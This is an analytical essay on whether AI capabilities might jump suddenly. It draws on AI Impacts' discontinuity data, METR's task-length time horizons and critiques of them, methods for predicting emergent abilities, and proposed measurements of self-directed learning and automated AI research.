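AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than expected from the past trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, so it came 95 years early. The group called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

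Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of roughly 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable produced one of 2,085 years in message speed. But chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and image recognition had none in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the main competition and helped start the current boom in AI.

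These rates are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of them would prove large and robust. That would be 8% of the technologies, which the essay suggests may still be too high.

The kind of measure also mattered:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
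|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a building's height | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical quantity, such as the intensity of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Someone with enough money can build an unusually tall tower, because most builders aren't trying to set a height record. Getting far ahead is harder when everyone in an industry is trying to improve the same thing. This fits Christiano's argument that developers gradually improve the abilities they aim for, while by-products can change quickly. But six trends are too few to establish a rule.

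Whether a trend jumped also depends on the curve people expected it to follow. In AI Impacts' data on British warships, two measures of ship size show a total of 17 jumps if growth was expected to be linear or exponential. If growth was expected to be hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, neither measure jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend.

In an earlier analysis, AI Impacts judged that a large jump was unlikely by default and found the arguments for treating human-level AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. That is a fair starting point, but it doesn't help predict when a jump might happen. The study also relied on long records of past progress, and researchers have no such record of how much AI systems can learn without help.

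### The length of tasks that models can finish

A well-known trend in AI comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given chance of success. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits the curve

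ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

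| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

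Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Counting only models since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, or a factor of about 7 a year. Since 2024 the doubling time has been 89 days.

Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

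Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models made the easier increase in 2024 and early 2025, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

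The doubling time has held up well to other checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

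METR also ran short of difficult tasks. Its set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

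A jump could therefore have gone unnoticed. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have grown from 5.3 hours to about 8 in that time. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes both that figure and a twelvefold increase.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

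Everyday work may lag further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows how risky it is to apply the trend to messier work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam was testing other people's extrapolations.

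### What a smooth trend can hide

An average can rise steadily while individual abilities change suddenly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve can still rise smoothly if different tasks go from always failed to always solved in different models.

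One such change may have happened recently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* looked at a model's ability to do tasks without writing out any reasoning, and its estimate implies that this ability has started to improve much faster. The estimate is a rough guess, because the study had too few long tasks and made assumptions to compensate.

Models can also pass a point that matters in practice while improving at a steady exponential rate. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and a company needs 80% reliability on projects that take a person 40 hours. The company has to wait until the 50% horizon reaches 200 hours. If the horizon starts at Opus 4.5's level and doubles every 131 days, that takes a little under two years. The company might then reorganise its work within months, even though the trend hasn't changed.

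Models could become able to complete a whole learning loop in the same way. METR's test would not show this directly, because people write each task and its scoring program, and nobody checks whether the model remembers anything afterwards.

Even people who follow the trend closely have misjudged its pace. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, a 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had made that forecast look much too low. Cotra didn't take that estimate literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts.

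### Predicting one ability before it appears

Developers can't predict from a trend in average ability when a particular skill will appear. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took small models that did no better than chance on a task when given a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned them on it. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a smaller scale than prompted ones, and fine-tuning on more examples lowered that scale further.

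Snell and colleagues fitted a formula to this shift and extrapolated it to the few examples in a prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples start to beat chance when their pretraining loss falls to 2.40. With 1,000 examples they need a loss of 2.35, and with 250 they need 2.30. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.05. With only 4 examples in a prompt, a model should therefore need a loss of about 2.15, and a scaling law gives the computation required to reach it.

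They tested the method on four sets of questions, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, where larger models had already shown the ability. In the best cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That helps a developer plan the next model, but it gives little warning. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, four times the computation lowers the loss by only about 7%.

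The method also needs a specific task and solved examples of it. To apply it to self-directed learning, researchers would have to collect records of systems noticing gaps, choosing goals and learning new skills, then fine-tune small models on those records. The forecast would still cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning or better memory could make the ability appear sooner than predicted.

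*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains part of the difficulty, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer follows scale fairly closely, but the test score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers offered. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 20%. It gets the question right if the most probable wrong answer has risen to 10%, but wrong if that answer has risen to 25%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

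Small experiments are a better guide to loss than many researchers had thought. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters. Other researchers had missed them because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Lourie and colleagues found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

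They still advise against relying on exact extrapolations, because small errors compound. They recommend using small models mainly to compare designs. Their largest test model was about 1/650 the size of GPT-3. Predicting particular abilities is even harder. They cite earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

Lourie and colleagues also rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. A developer could still predict a future model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do, because no existing model has reached that loss. Developers also keep changing their training data, so a new model may have different abilities from an earlier one with the same loss.

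### Signs of self-directed learning

Researchers could watch for unaided learning more directly. Three measurements would help to distinguish a threshold from gradual change:

| Measurement | Would favour a threshold | Would favour gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Human help needed for each unfamiliar skill | Falls to zero for many unrelated skills within one or two generations of models | Falls by a similar factor each generation, and reaches zero at different times for different skills |
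| Gains on work that has no automatic check | Begin to keep pace with gains on checkable work, without special training | Keep lagging, and catch up only in fields where people supply the feedback |
| How much a system can improve another system on a fixed budget | Grows with each generation | Stays level or shrinks |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in 8, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

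If each new generation brought the same proportional saving, the 8 hours would shrink to about 25 minutes after five generations, but never to zero. Researchers should therefore also count how many skills need no help, and record what the human helpers did. Ten minutes spent choosing a goal is stronger evidence of dependence than an hour spent fixing typing errors. METR's pilot used one task that people had chosen, so it measured assistance with research. A test of learning would use unfamiliar skills from several fields and retest the system weeks later.

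The evidence so far on the second measurement favours gradual change. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with automatic checks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong described a similar result from Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work.

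A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can hide gradual progress, as other all-or-nothing scores do. Staff could instead rate each design on a scale, or record how long they would need to make it usable. These measures might show a change coming before any design was useful.

For the third measurement, Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces better models. Suppose a 10% improvement in models adds 20% to labour, the added labour raises total effort by 10%, and the extra effort improves the next models by 8%. Each round's improvement is then 0.8 times the one before, so the gains shrink. If the extra effort improved the next models by 12% instead, the gains would grow.

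After METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Davidson concluded that the first link was much stronger than expected. The doubling was also evidence against the view that a shortage of computation would block any large speed-up, but it was not evidence against a shortage later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

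The same estimate surprised the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expect such an AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Much of the evidence behind METR's estimate came from inside Anthropic, so outsiders may learn of the next change only after it has begun.
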